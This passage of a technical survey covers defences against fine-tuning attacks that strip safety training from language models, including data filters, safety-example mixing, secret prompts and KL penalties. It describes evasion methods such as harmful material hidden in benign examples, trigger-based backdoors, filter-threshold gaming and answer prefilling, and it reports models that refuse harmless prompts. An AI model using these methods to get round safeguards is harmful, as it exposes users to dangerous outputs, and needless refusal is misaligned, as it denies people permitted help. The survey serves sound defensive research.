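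Hu and colleagues prove that the gradient score approximates the ideal score when the learning rate is small and each update is bounded. The theorem does not limit how much harm the tuned model can do. In practice, they simplify the formula by using only the original weights and a single harmful question. The choice of question seems to matter little, since scores from one question correlated at 0.92 with the average from nine others.

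The original model has to be safe for the scores to be useful. When Hu and colleagues computed the scores with a model that had already been trained on harmful data, the scores no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones. This could matter if a service lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned.

### SEAL: learning which examples to keep

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, treat the choice of data as something to optimise. The provider supplies M safe examples, $s_1$ to $s_M$, and each of the customer's N examples, $x_1$ to $x_N$, gets an adjustable weight, $w_i$. SEAL then looks for the weights that solve two nested problems:

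$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{j=1}^{M} L(s_j, \theta_w)\quad\text{where } \theta_w \text{ is the } \theta \text{ that minimises}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L(x_i, \theta)$$

Here L is the loss on one example, and θ are the model's parameters. The inner problem, on the right, is to fine-tune the model on the weighted data. The outer problem is to choose the example weights so that the tuned model also has a low loss on the safe examples.

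An exact solution would need a full fine-tuning run after every change to the examples' weights, so SEAL trains the model and adjusts these weights at the same time. One copy of the model trains on both the customer's data and the safe data, and a second copy trains on the customer's data alone. If the first copy has a higher loss on an example than the second, learning the safe data has probably made that example harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. The provider then ranks the examples by weight, keeps the top 80% and fine-tunes the original safety-trained model on them. In the main experiments, SEAL saves memory by leaving out the second copy and lowering the weights of examples with a high loss, which may also penalise examples that are merely difficult.

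In the main experiments, the fine-tuning data contained 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare filtered and unfiltered models' answers to harmful prompts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4 chose the SEAL model's answers over the unfiltered model's 69.3% of the time. It chose the answers of a model tuned on a random 80% of the data over the unfiltered model's 56.3% of the time. For Merlinite-7B, the figures were 61.5% and 50.0%.

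These win rates show which model was better, but not how often either complied. The test also suited SEAL, because about 20% of the data were unsafe and the filter deleted 20%. A provider would not know the right share to delete in advance, but keeping anything from 20% to 80% of the data gave fairly similar safety on Merlinite-7B.

Training the weights requires a lot of compute. It took 14 hours with a small model selecting the data, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset.

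### How the filters compare

Hu and colleagues tested several filters on the same data. They mixed 1,000 dialogues and their summaries with 100 harmful examples, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked it 100 harmful questions. The harmful examples were of three kinds: direct instructions for harmful acts, milder toxic conversations, and examples with no openly harmful content that give the model a new, obedient persona. The table gives attack success rates, which they measured by searching the answers for refusal phrases.

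| | Harmful instructions | Toxic conversations | New persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| No filter | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| SEAL | 98% | 15% | not reported |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard worked well on the harmful instructions but did not prevent most of the damage from the persona examples. The Moderation tool let through enough harmful instructions that the model complied with three-quarters of the questions. When other harmless data replaced the dialogues, the Moderation tool's results ranged from 52% to 98%, while GradShield's stayed at or below 5%.

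SEAL made almost no difference, though the dataset was about a hundredth the size of the one its designers used. GradShield did best in every column, but Hu and colleagues designed it and chose the tests. The figures for toxic conversations are too close together to mean much. Using the Moderation tool appeared to raise the attack success rate from 16% to 21%, but the increase was probably due to chance.

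### Harmless data can weaken safety

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that ordinary data could make a model somewhat less safe. Later work showed that some harmless examples do far more damage than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson removed openly harmful entries from two public sets of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, then searched the rest for examples that resembled known harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 71% of harmful requests after training on 100 such examples from Alpaca, compared with 13% after training on 100 random ones and 66% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions, which contain nothing harmful for a classifier to detect.

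Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, got similar results without harmful examples for comparison. They selected outliers, which are examples with an unusually strong effect on the model during training. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 3.47 after training on 100 outliers from Alpaca and 3.71 after training on 100 from Dolly. Training on openly harmful examples gave 3.55, and training on random examples gave no more than 1.21.

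OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged fewer of the outliers than of the examples in a standard harmful dataset. Keeping a model's weights secret would not prevent this kind of selection, because outliers chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened the safety of other models, including one ten times as large.

These findings might seem to favour filters like GradShield. If a few unusual examples did all the damage, a provider could identify them by their effect on the model and delete them. The ranking by He et al. gave this some support, since training on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples left the attack success rate at only 3.8%.

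However, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., September 2026) reported that outliers are enough to cause the damage, but that it also occurs without them. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two of which had received extra safety training. Tuning on 100 random examples from Alpaca raised the models' compliance with harmful requests from 0–6% to 60–86%. When they instead used both earlier selection methods in reverse, to pick the 100 examples that should conflict least with safety, compliance still reached 53–71%.

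It is unclear why random examples did so much more damage here than in He and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so the difference may come from the models, although the test questions and judges also differed.

The training method also affects how often a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. Guo and colleagues got their highest compliance rates by adjusting all the weights. With LoRA, the Llama models complied with 2% to 25% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples, and three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with less than 5%. After 5,000 examples, these rates rose to 31% to 59% for Llama and 9% to 21% for Qwen.

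Adjusting all the weights also reduced the standard Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 68.6 to 55.0, a loss of a fifth that would be well over a limit like *TamperBench*'s 10%. But the standard Qwen model lost only 6% of its score and still complied with 64% of harmful requests, so this compliance is not just a sign of a broken model.

Choi and colleagues' results also suggest that an example's label doesn't always match its effect on the model. In their test with 30% harmful data, they tried a filter that deleted exactly the examples labelled harmful. The tuned model still gave harmful answers to 32.0% of the questions, compared with 40.9% without a filter. SAFT reached 29.6% even though it misses many harmful examples. They explain that it also deletes some examples that are labelled harmless but do damage.

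A filter based on effects can therefore catch some damage that a classifier would miss, as GradShield did with the persona examples. Hu and colleagues' tests did not include ordinary instructions of the kind that the He and Guan groups selected. If almost every example in a dataset does a little damage, no threshold will separate the bad ones from the rest, and the provider has to reject the job or change how it trains the model.

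### Harmful data can look harmless

Classifiers usually judge an example as a whole, so an attacker can hide harmful material among harmless text. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed harmful questions and answers inside longer examples of ordinary schoolwork. Two guard models, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, blocked these examples much less often than the same harmful material on its own, but models trained on the data still learnt from the hidden part. After ordinary fine-tuning on mixtures of this kind, three open models complied with 38% to 92% of harmful requests.

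An and colleagues conclude that a defence should work on individual tokens. Their method keeps every example but weakens the training signal from suspicious tokens. It uses two reference models: the original, and a copy that the provider has deliberately made unsafe. For each token in a training answer, let r be the probability that the safe model gives it, divided by the probability that the unsafe model gives it. In ordinary text the two models mostly agree, and r is close to 1. In a harmful answer, r can be far lower. With the settings in the paper, the method multiplies the training signal from each token by roughly

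$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{2r}{1+r}\right).$$

A token with r = 0.1 keeps about 18% of its normal influence, and one with r = 0.01 about 2%.

The results varied widely with the surrounding text and the model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method reduced the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.3% when the surrounding text was school mathematics, but only from 77.2% to 48.7% when it was dialogue summaries. On Gemma-3-4B-IT with dialogue summaries, the rate fell from 90.0% to 75.4%. The method also depends on what the unsafe copy has learnt. If an attacker chooses a kind of harm that the unsafe copy's training did not cover, the two reference models may give similar probabilities, and r will stay close to 1.

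Material hidden in the fine-tuning data can also create a backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. In experiments by An and colleagues, the trigger was ordinary schoolwork. After standard fine-tuning, their models complied with fewer than 2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 71% to 91% with it.

Backdoors are a particular problem for GradShield because it scores the data only if the tuned model fails a safety test. A model with a backdoor could pass, and the provider would accept the job without scoring the examples. Hu and colleagues say their method does not cover backdoors or harmful text written in a cipher. They tested one simple evasion, in which every harmful answer began with "I", like a refusal. GradShield kept the attack success rate to 7%, which is encouraging, but an attacker who knows the scoring rule could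 try many other variations.

Better classifiers would not solve the whole problem, because an attack can succeed even when every training example and every later answer is harmless by itself. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed this on OpenAI's service. To detect such an attack, a provider would have to examine the dataset as a whole or audit the tuned model.

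### What slips through

Suppose a customer submits 10,000 examples, of which 200 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful examples and wrongly deletes 3% of the harmless ones.

| | Submitted | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,800 | 294 | 9,506 |

More than half of the deleted examples are harmless. Losing 294 harmless examples may not matter if they are spread evenly across the customer's data, but false alarms probably cluster around sensitive subjects. A hospital or a security company could lose many of the examples it cares about most. A stricter threshold makes this worse. Choi and colleagues had to discard more than half of the data to lower the rate of harmful answers to 26.3%.

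Ten harmful examples remain, the same number that Qi and colleagues needed to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but the count alone is not enough to compare the two cases. In that attack, the ten examples were the whole dataset, so every gradient step pushed the model towards compliance. Here they are about 0.1% of the data. With batches of 20, an epoch has 476 steps, and at most ten of those include a harmful example. In most of those ten, the other 19 examples train the model on the customer's task. The steps without harmful examples may undo some of the damage or, as Guo and colleagues' results suggest, add to it.

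Experiments with data that mix harmful and ordinary examples are a better guide. Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness rose with the share of harmful data, while accuracy on the ordinary task hardly changed, so a customer might not notice anything wrong. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the model trained without filtering gave harmful answers to 35.2% of questions when 10% of the data were harmful and 40.9% when 30% were.

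Guan and colleagues found that a smaller share of outliers, 20 in a set of 2,000 (1%), also clearly raised harmfulness. The effect was larger with small batches, perhaps because fewer other examples diluted each outlier. Ten stray examples among 9,516 (about 0.1%) may well do little, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments tested a share that low.

An attacker can get more harmful examples past a filter by submitting more of them. If the filter catches 95%, someone who submits 2,000 harmful examples and nothing else would have 100 left. That is as many as the larger attacks of 2023 used, with no harmless data to dilute them. The provider can easily stop this version of the attack by rejecting any dataset in which the filter flags too many examples.

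The limit on flags has to allow for false alarms. Suppose the provider accepts up to 500 flags in a dataset of 10,000 examples. With the same error rates, an attacker could include about 217 harmful examples before reaching the limit, and about 11 of them would get through the filter. If the attacker finds a kind of harmful example that the filter catches only 10% of the time, they could include about 2,860, and about 2,570 would get through. If the filter flags the attacker's examples no more often than harmless ones, every example in the dataset could be harmful without exceeding the limit.

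## Mixing safety examples into the training data

A provider can add safety examples to the customer's training data instead of deleting harmful examples. Each safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal or another safe answer. The provider doesn't have to recognise harmful data, so this defence may help with datasets that would pass a filter. But it works only if refusals learned from a few hundred prompts extend to other requests, the customer's data doesn't outweigh the safety examples, and the provider controls the mix.

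If the customer supplies N examples, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and the provider adds M safety examples, $s_1$ to $s_M$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i,\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L(s_j,\theta)$$

L is again the loss on one example, and λ is the weight on the safety loss. If the provider shuffles the two sets together, every example counts equally and λ is M/N. Adding M = 300 safety examples to N = 10,000 user examples gives a λ of 0.03, and the safety examples make up 2.9% of the mixture. With batches of 20, more than half of the gradient steps would include no safety example. Showing each safety example ten times would raise λ to 0.3.

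Some methods instead fix the share of safety data. *GR-SAP* (2026), which uses the model itself to generate this data, sets the share at 10% by default. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) got their best results with a different safety term, which trains the tuned model to reproduce stored raw scores that the original model gave to possible next tokens on harmful prompts.

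Minimising a weighted sum of the task and safety losses does not limit how much the safety loss can rise. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, aim for the model to learn the task while its safety loss rises by no more than a small amount ε. But even a method that always met this limit would bound the loss only on the safety examples, not on other harmful requests.

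### Early results and needless refusals

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. The starting models had no safety training, so the examples had to teach refusals, not just preserve them. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the ordinary instructions alone gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The safety examples hardly changed general ability. Accuracy on one reading test was 77.2% without them and 77.1% with 2,000.

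However, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds. The safety examples made up 9% of the mixture, close to the default share in *GR-SAP*, although the models and examples differ. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected expert attackers to get around the refusals.

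### Copying the style of the customer's data

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests written like the safety examples but comply with those written like the customer's data. To prevent this, *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) uses another language model to rewrite the safety examples in the customer's format and style.

They tested this against an attacker who reformats harmless data, such as multiple-choice questions, to make the model more obedient. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the reformatted examples in any dataset. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, mixing in 1% rewritten safety examples usually kept the attack success rate below 5%. With one of the attacker's formats, ordinary safety examples left the rate at 40% or more even when they made up half of the mixture. On GPT-3.5, three reformatted datasets produced rates of 28% to 56% without safety examples,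 0% to 24% with 10% ordinary ones, and 0% with 10% rewritten ones. The rewritten examples also tended to cause more refusals of harmless prompts than ordinary ones did.

The provider has to repeat the rewriting for each customer, and the rewriting model takes the customer's data as input. Eiras and colleagues point out that an attacker could write examples that make the rewriting model produce ineffective or even harmful "safety" examples. The attacker would then partly control the mix, even though the provider runs the fine-tuning.

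### Safety prompts and secret prompts

Many providers put a safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful but safe, before each user's message. Models are usually fine-tuned and deployed with the same prompt. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that it was safer to leave the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and add it only in deployment.

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics. The model complied with 18.1% of direct harmful requests when they used the safety prompt in both training and deployment, but only 1.1% when they used it in deployment alone. Mathematics accuracy was 30.0% with the deployment-only prompt, compared with 33.5% when the prompt was used in both stages. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the prompt only in deployment gave an attack success rate of 4.5% instead of 27.0%. Any new tendency to comply may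 be tied to the prompt format the model saw in training, but Lyu and colleagues say that the mechanism is not well understood. They designed the method for people who fine-tune on harmless data, so these results are little evidence of how well it would resist deliberate attacks on the training.

Backdoor-enhanced alignment is meant to defend against deliberate attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, put a secret prompt of 150 random tokens at the start of each safety example. The model learns to link the secret prompt with safe answers, and the provider then adds this prompt to every request in deployment. The researchers tested the method with 11 safety examples against 100 harmful ones, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker.

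| Attack success rate | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| No defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| 11 safety examples with the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

Without the secret prompt in deployment, the protected Llama model complied with 26.2% of the requests. Much of the protection therefore depends on the provider controlling deployment as well as training, and on keeping the prompt secret. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens because users might guess a meaningful prompt and then train the model to ignore it. The harmful examples came from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, so nobody had designed them to defeat this defence. An attacker who knew about the method might do better, even without knowing the exact prompt.

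### Choosing the safety examples

According to a survey by Li and colleagues, plain mixing typically needs large amounts of safety data. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which proposes repairing a tuned model with a single example, reports the same problem with Lisa, another method that uses safety data during fine-tuning. The amount of data a provider needs depends partly on which examples it picks.

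Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared four kinds of safety example and found that refusals of harmful requests worked best. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a mix of safety examples and 20,000 ordinary instructions. The table compares random examples with refusals spread evenly over categories of harm, on test prompts strengthened with attack techniques.

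| Safety examples | Share of the mixture | Attack success rate, random | Attack success rate, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Choosing the safety examples helped most when there were few of them. With 500 examples, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point, and increasing the number to 1,000 changed little for either.

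All these examples came from one carefully built dataset. With other datasets, random examples can do harm, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found when they fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. DataRx picks examples that should teach the model something it doesn't already do. It gives each answer a refusal score, R, which is high if the model's internal representation of the answer is closer to typical refusals than to typical compliant answers. For each harmful request x, it calculates

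$$R(x, \text{safe answer}) - R(x, \text{model's own answer})$$

and keeps the examples with the largest differences. If the safe answer scores 0.4 and the model's own answer scores −0.2, the difference is 0.6. If the model already refuses and scores 0.35, the difference is only 0.05.

The next table gives average attack success rates with examples from two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis.

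| | No safety examples | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, DataRx | Aegis, random | Aegis, DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe, which Zhang and colleagues blame on noisy examples in the dataset. DataRx selects only from refusals of harmful requests, which probably explains part of its advantage, since choosing refusals by category, as Pham and colleagues did, lowered the Llama figure from 59.2% to 27.9%. But a simpler test also supports the idea behind DataRx. When every safety example had the same refusal as its answer, requests the model had previously answered unsafely gave more protection than requests it already refused.

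Selecting safety examples more carefully does not prevent needless refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in models trained on the hardest half of a set of harmful prompts instead of a random half. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like attacks restored some of the lost helpfulness but raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points.

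The best safety examples may also depend on the customer's task. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that different tasks put different safety behaviours at risk, so its method chooses safety examples to suit the task and updates the choice during training. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) combines examples that clinicians have checked with others chosen by an algorithm, and sets the influence of the whole safety set separately.

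### Accidental failures

The studies disagree about how often ordinary customers need this protection. Eiras and colleagues concluded that people who fine-tune on tasks with clear right answers are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such tasks made models substantially less safe, especially with a higher learning rate or a model that was less safe to begin with. The higher rate usually improved accuracy, so a well-meaning customer might choose it.

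Refusals extend beyond the prompts in the safety set, as Pham and colleagues' tests with attack-strengthened prompts show, but the protection is uneven. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples written as questions protected less well against harmful requests written as instructions. Lyu and colleagues mixed 2,483 safety examples with mathematics data and found a larger gap in protection between direct harmful requests, which resembled the safety examples, and requests that began as a mathematics problem and ended by asking for something harmful.

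| Attack success rate, Llama-2-7B-Chat without a safety prompt | Direct requests | Requests disguised as mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4% |
| Mathematics data only | 11.0% | 22% |
| Mathematics data and safety examples | 0.3% | 14% |

A provider who tested only direct requests would have concluded that the tuned model was safer than the original. The result for disguised requests comes from a single training run and 100 prompts built around one harmful task, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the same pattern appeared with two other prompt formats.

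Safety examples can also miss a whole type of harm. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 harmless examples in which keeping or sharing data was appropriate, as it often is in research. The models then gave similar advice where it would violate somebody's privacy. The share of bad answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%. Mixing in as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably lower that share.

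Just 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to its original level. The answers came from the same generated set as the test questions, so the repair might work less well in practice. The provider would also have to know in advance that research data could damage privacy advice. Bakman and colleagues built most of their datasets to produce this kind of failure, but they also found a smaller one with examples selected from Dolly, the public instruction dataset.

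### Outweighing the safety examples

An attacker can add harmful examples until they outweigh the refusals. In a simplified case, the model either refuses or complies and cannot tell the attacker's requests from those in the safety set. If $n_h$ harmful examples teach it to comply, $n_s$ safety examples teach it to refuse, and each safety example counts w times as much as a harmful one, the loss is lowest when the probability of refusal is

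$$p = \frac{w\,n_s}{w\,n_s+n_h}$$

If 300 safety examples are mixed with 100 harmful examples and all are weighted equally, the safety examples make up 75% of the combined weight. With 2,700 harmful examples, their share falls to 10%, and the provider would have to weight each safety example 81 times as heavily as each harmful one to raise it to 90%. The provider doesn't know how many harmful examples got past the filter, and using such a high weight for every customer would probably make the models refuse many harmless requests.

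Real models can do better than this formula predicts, because they start with a strong tendency to refuse and training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum. The formula predicts compliance with 90% of requests for the 11 ordinary safety examples and 100 harmful ones in Wang and colleagues' test, but they measured 35% and 60%. The number of harmful examples still matters a great deal. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that, without added safety examples, a Llama 3 model's harmfulness score rose from 2 to 71 on a 100-point scale as the harmful share of the user's data went from zero to one half.

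The attack works better if the model can tell the provider's safety requests from the attacker's requests. The model can then learn to refuse the first and comply with the second, so both parts of the training loss can be low at once. Raising λ, the weight on the safety examples, would not fix this, because the model already fits those examples. Rewriting the safety examples in the customer's style makes the two sets harder to separate, but the attacker supplies the text whose style the rewriting model has to copy.

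## Penalties and limits on how far the model may change

A provider can also limit what training does to the model, whatever the data contain. The original model refuses most harmful requests, so a tuned model that stays close to it should refuse them too. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D(\theta,\theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ is the original weights and θ is the tuned weights. $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the customer's data, D measures the distance between the two models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some methods forbid certain changes instead of penalising them.

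The approach works only if D is large whenever the model becomes unsafe and the limit is loose enough for the customer's task.

### Distance between weights

The simplest choice of D is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, which is the sum of the squared changes. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, combined this penalty with safety examples. Training alternates between a phase on the safety examples, with loss f, and a phase on the customer's data, with loss h. In cycle t, the two phases aim for

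$$\tilde w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\, f(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2,\qquad w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\, h(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-\tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

In each phase, a penalty called a proximal term grows as the weights move away from those that the previous phase produced. If only two weights change, by 0.3 and 0.4, the squared distance is 0.25, and with ρ = 1 the penalty is 0.125.

The penalty lets the provider spend less time on safety examples. Without it, the tuned model gave unsafe answers to 46.0% of harmful prompts when the phases were equally long, and to 48.4% when only 100 of every 1,000 steps used safety examples. With no safety steps, the figure was 51.6%.

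In the main experiments, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had safety-trained themselves. They fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of short texts, using 5,000 examples, 10% of which were harmful. The table shows the effect of strengthening the penalty when 100 of every 1,000 steps are safety steps.

| ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
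| Unsafe answers | 49.0% | 47.4% | 41.7% | 40.9% | 37.1% | 36.3% |
| Task accuracy | 95.4% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 94.5% |

The loss of accuracy is small, but sentiment classification is an easy task. On school mathematics, Lisa reduced the same model's unsafe answers from 52.3% to 36.8% and its accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%. The starting model was also poorly protected, and answered about a third of the harmful prompts unsafely even after fine-tuning on clean data. Lisa therefore removed most of the added harm but left a model that was still unsafe much of the time.

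Huang and colleagues also tried the proximal term without any safety examples. Averaged over datasets with 0% to 30% harmful data, this gave fewer unsafe answers than the full method (32.5% against 39.6%) but lower accuracy (87.0% against 94.8%). An older method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes most heavily in the weights that mattered most for earlier training. It did worse than both on each measure, with 42.9% unsafe answers and 18.2% accuracy.

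Lisa's penalty measures distance from the model at the end of the previous phase, so many small moves can add up, and the total distance from the original model is not capped. Lisa's theorem covers only convergence. If ρ is large enough and the losses meet certain conditions, training approaches a point where the gradients of the safety loss and the task loss cancel out, but the safety loss there could still be high.

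A distance penalty can still help when combined with a filter. Huang and colleagues filtered the training data with a classifier that misses 7.7% of harmful text. After ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data, 39.1% of the model's answers were unsafe, averaged over datasets that were 10% to 100% harmful. Adding Lisa lowered this to 34.2%.

### Divergence between outputs

A small change in weights can have a large effect on answers, as Chen and colleagues' search for the most damaging direction showed. A KL penalty avoids this problem by comparing the models' predictions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used

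$$L = L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0),$$

where the program computes the divergence on the customer's own training examples. This is cheap with LoRA, because switching off the added matrices gives back the original model.

Being close to the original on average is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the original model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and the tuned model 50% of the time. The divergence of the original from the tuned model is

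$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64\ \text{nats},$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If one prompt in a thousand is of this kind and nothing else changes, the average divergence is only 0.0006 nats. Measured in the opposite direction, even certain compliance costs no more than ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, on that prompt. A provider who capped the average at 0.005 nats would therefore accept a model that complied with every harmful request.

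Capping the divergence on each harmful prompt would give much more protection. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the probability of any outcome can differ between two distributions by at most the square root of half their divergence. If the divergence over whole answers to a prompt is at most 0.02 nats, the probability of compliance can rise by at most 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. This bound holds whatever data the customer supplied.

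A cap on how far the fine-tuned model may diverge from the original gives a guarantee only for prompts on which somebody has checked the cap. A KL penalty discourages divergence without capping it, and the customer's data may contain no harmful requests on which to measure it. The provider could add a set of harmful prompts and test the finished model on them, but the result would not guarantee how the model responds to a request in a different form.

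### The first tokens of an answer

According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety-trained models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, and the difference fades as the answer goes on. This suggests that safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin an answer. If an answer begins by complying with a harmful request, there may be little to stop the model from continuing.

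The paper's method of fine-tuning therefore protects the early tokens more strongly than the later ones. A general way to write such a constraint is

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\sum_{t}\lambda_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where x is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token t, and λₜ is large for the first few tokens and small for the rest. A customer who wants long summaries or mathematical solutions loses little, because the model learns most of the task from later tokens. The cost could be higher for a classifier whose whole answer is one word.

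*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects particular tokens instead of positions. It picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities on harmful questions differ most between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model, then constrains the model's confidence in those tokens during fine-tuning.

Both approaches protect the usual form of a refusal. An attacker who knew this could look for answers that begin in the usual way and turn harmful later, much like the evasion that Hu and colleagues tried against GradShield. If the weights are released, the attacker can also write the opening of the answer and let the model continue, so the model never has to generate the protected tokens.

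### The comparison of in-training defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared several of these methods on a different kind of damage, emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered in 2025. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour may start to behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

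The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. After fine-tuning, another language model judged the answers to 24 general questions and to questions from the same field as the training data. The comparison included five kinds of defence besides the KL penalty:

- A method called LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activations.
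- Persona vectors push the activations in an "evil" direction during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, again so that the weights need not change as much.
- Random mixing adds 5% of ordinary, harmless examples.
- Selective mixing adds 5% of harmless examples that an aligned model predicts much better than deliberately misaligned models do. It leaves out refusals, which had made the tuned model's answers less coherent.

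The table gives averages over the four datasets. The last column comes from a separate, harmless arithmetic task in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings.

| | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field | Accuracy on altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
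| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| Random mixing | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| Selective mixing | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment, but the model could not learn the altered arithmetic at all. By keeping the model close to the original, the penalty seems to have held it to the ordinary meaning of the symbols. The penalty did no such damage on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, where accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

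Kaczér and colleagues preferred selective mixing, which does not limit change directly. They counted misaligned answers in the field the model was trained on as a success, because these showed that the defence had not obstructed learning. A provider might disagree, since after training on the medical data, the model with selective mixing still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, compared with 36% under the KL penalty.

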